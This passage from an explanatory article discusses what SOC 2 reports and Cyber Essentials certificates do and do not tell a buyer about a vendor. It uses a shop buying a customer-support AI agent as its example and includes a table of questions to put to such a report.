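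Templates could well explain why two reports share the same wording, but not why a report describes a test that nobody carried out. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may face liability and regulatory problems if they relied on flawed certifications.

### What an examination still adds

A properly conducted SOC 2 examination gives a vendor reasons to do useful work that it might otherwise put off. The vendor has to document its system, and an accountant will probably ask for records of access reviews and incidents. A small vendor that expects these requests every year is less likely to leave a former employee's account open. Cyber Essentials seems to have a similar effect. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 88% of certificate users said the scheme had improved their understanding of how to reduce security risks, although they were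 giving their own opinion of a scheme they chose to join.

A report from an independent accountant is also better evidence than a vendor's own statement. The accountant must follow professional standards, and clients or other accountants can report violations to a state licensing board. The shop couldn't easily inspect the vendor itself. Schoenfeld points out that Amazon Web Services couldn't let every customer audit its systems without considerable disruption, so it pays for one examination and shares the report.

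A buyer can also use the report as leverage. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes that some organisations use these reports to decide whether to start or keep working with a supplier. The shop could require a new report every year and set a deadline for fixing any failure that affects the agent. It should put these terms in its contract with the vendor, because audit firms typically can't be held liable for a breach.

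### A signal that few buyers read

A buyer learns little from the existence of a SOC 2 report if careful and careless vendors are almost equally likely to have one. Suppose 70% of vendors are careful, and that 99% of the careful vendors and 90% of the careless ones have a report. Learning only that a vendor has a report raises the probability that it is careful from 70% to 72%, while learning that it has none lowers the probability to 19%. It is therefore reasonable to reject vendors for lacking a report, but having one is a poor basis for choosing among the rest.

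The contents could reveal much more, but companies often screen suppliers without requesting the report, as Underhill found. This affects what vendors buy. Suppose a thorough examination costs $60,000 and a templated one costs $10,000. The vendor has 100 potential customers, each worth $5,000 in profit, and a share q of them would read a poor report and walk away. The thorough examination pays for itself only if:

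100 × $5,000 × q > $50,000

A vendor saves $50,000 by choosing the templated report. It loses more than that in profit only if more than 10% of customers read the report and act on it. If only 5% do, it loses $25,000.

Each buyer also has an incentive to leave reading the SOC 2 report to others, because it takes hours and much of the benefit goes to other customers when the vendor improves. SOC 2 reports are restricted to specified readers, so a buyer who finds a bad one can't publish it to warn others.

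A certificate is more useful when it lets buyers spend less time on basic questions. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, organisations that checked their suppliers spent an average of 264 minutes checking each supplier that had no Cyber Essentials certificate. They estimated that the basic certificate saved 58 of those minutes and the Plus version 84. If a SOC 2 report saves the shop an hour of questions about staff logins and backups, the shop could spend that hour on what the agent can do.

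### Questions to ask about a report on an agent

| Question | A reassuring answer | A reason to ask more |
|---|---|---|
| Did the examination include this agent? | The system description names the agent, its model and its tools | The agent launched after the period ended |
| Who was the accountant? | A firm with a recent, satisfactory peer review and experience with agents | A few examiners who sign a very large number of reports |
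| Who chose the accountant and set the fee? | The agent vendor chose, and the accountant set the fee | A compliance-software vendor did both |
| Which risks did the accountant consider? | Injected tickets, wrong refunds and leaks between customers | Only passwords, laptops and offices |
| How did the accountant test the refund limit? | By trying a refund above it and checking that the refund service refused | By asking a manager whether the limit worked |
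| What went wrong during the period? | Each failed test has an explanation and a dated fix | The agent's account had too much access and still does |
| Which controls must the shop provide? | A list of settings that the shop can check | No controls at all |
| What has changed since then? | A dated list of new models, tools and permissions, with test results | The vendor doesn't know which model version it uses |

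The shop can answer some of these questions without the vendor's help. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) says the AICPA has a database showing each firm's peer review status and the date of its latest review. Plante Moran, which performs SOC examinations itself, also considers it reasonable to request the peer review report and ask about any relationship with a software provider.

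The answer about the refund limit will be in the list of tests, where the verbs show how the accountant checked each control. "Inquired" means the accountant asked somebody, while "inspected" means the accountant looked at evidence and "reperformed" means the accountant repeated the control. The Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed reports may rely too heavily on the client's word. A manager's word is especially weak evidence about an agent, because the manager may not know what the agent does when a customer rephrases a request.

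Mondaq's *The evolution of SOC reporting* recommends investigating a SOC report that leaves no controls to the customer. In the benchmark study it describes, 81.9% of reports listed between 0 and 20 such controls. An agent always leaves some settings to the customer, so a report that lists no customer controls has probably missed something.

If two of the shop's suppliers used the same accounting firm, the shop can compare their reports, much as peer reviewers do. It should expect the same legal wording and some of the same tests of logins and backups. But if one supplier provides a support agent and the other runs payroll, their risk assessments should differ.
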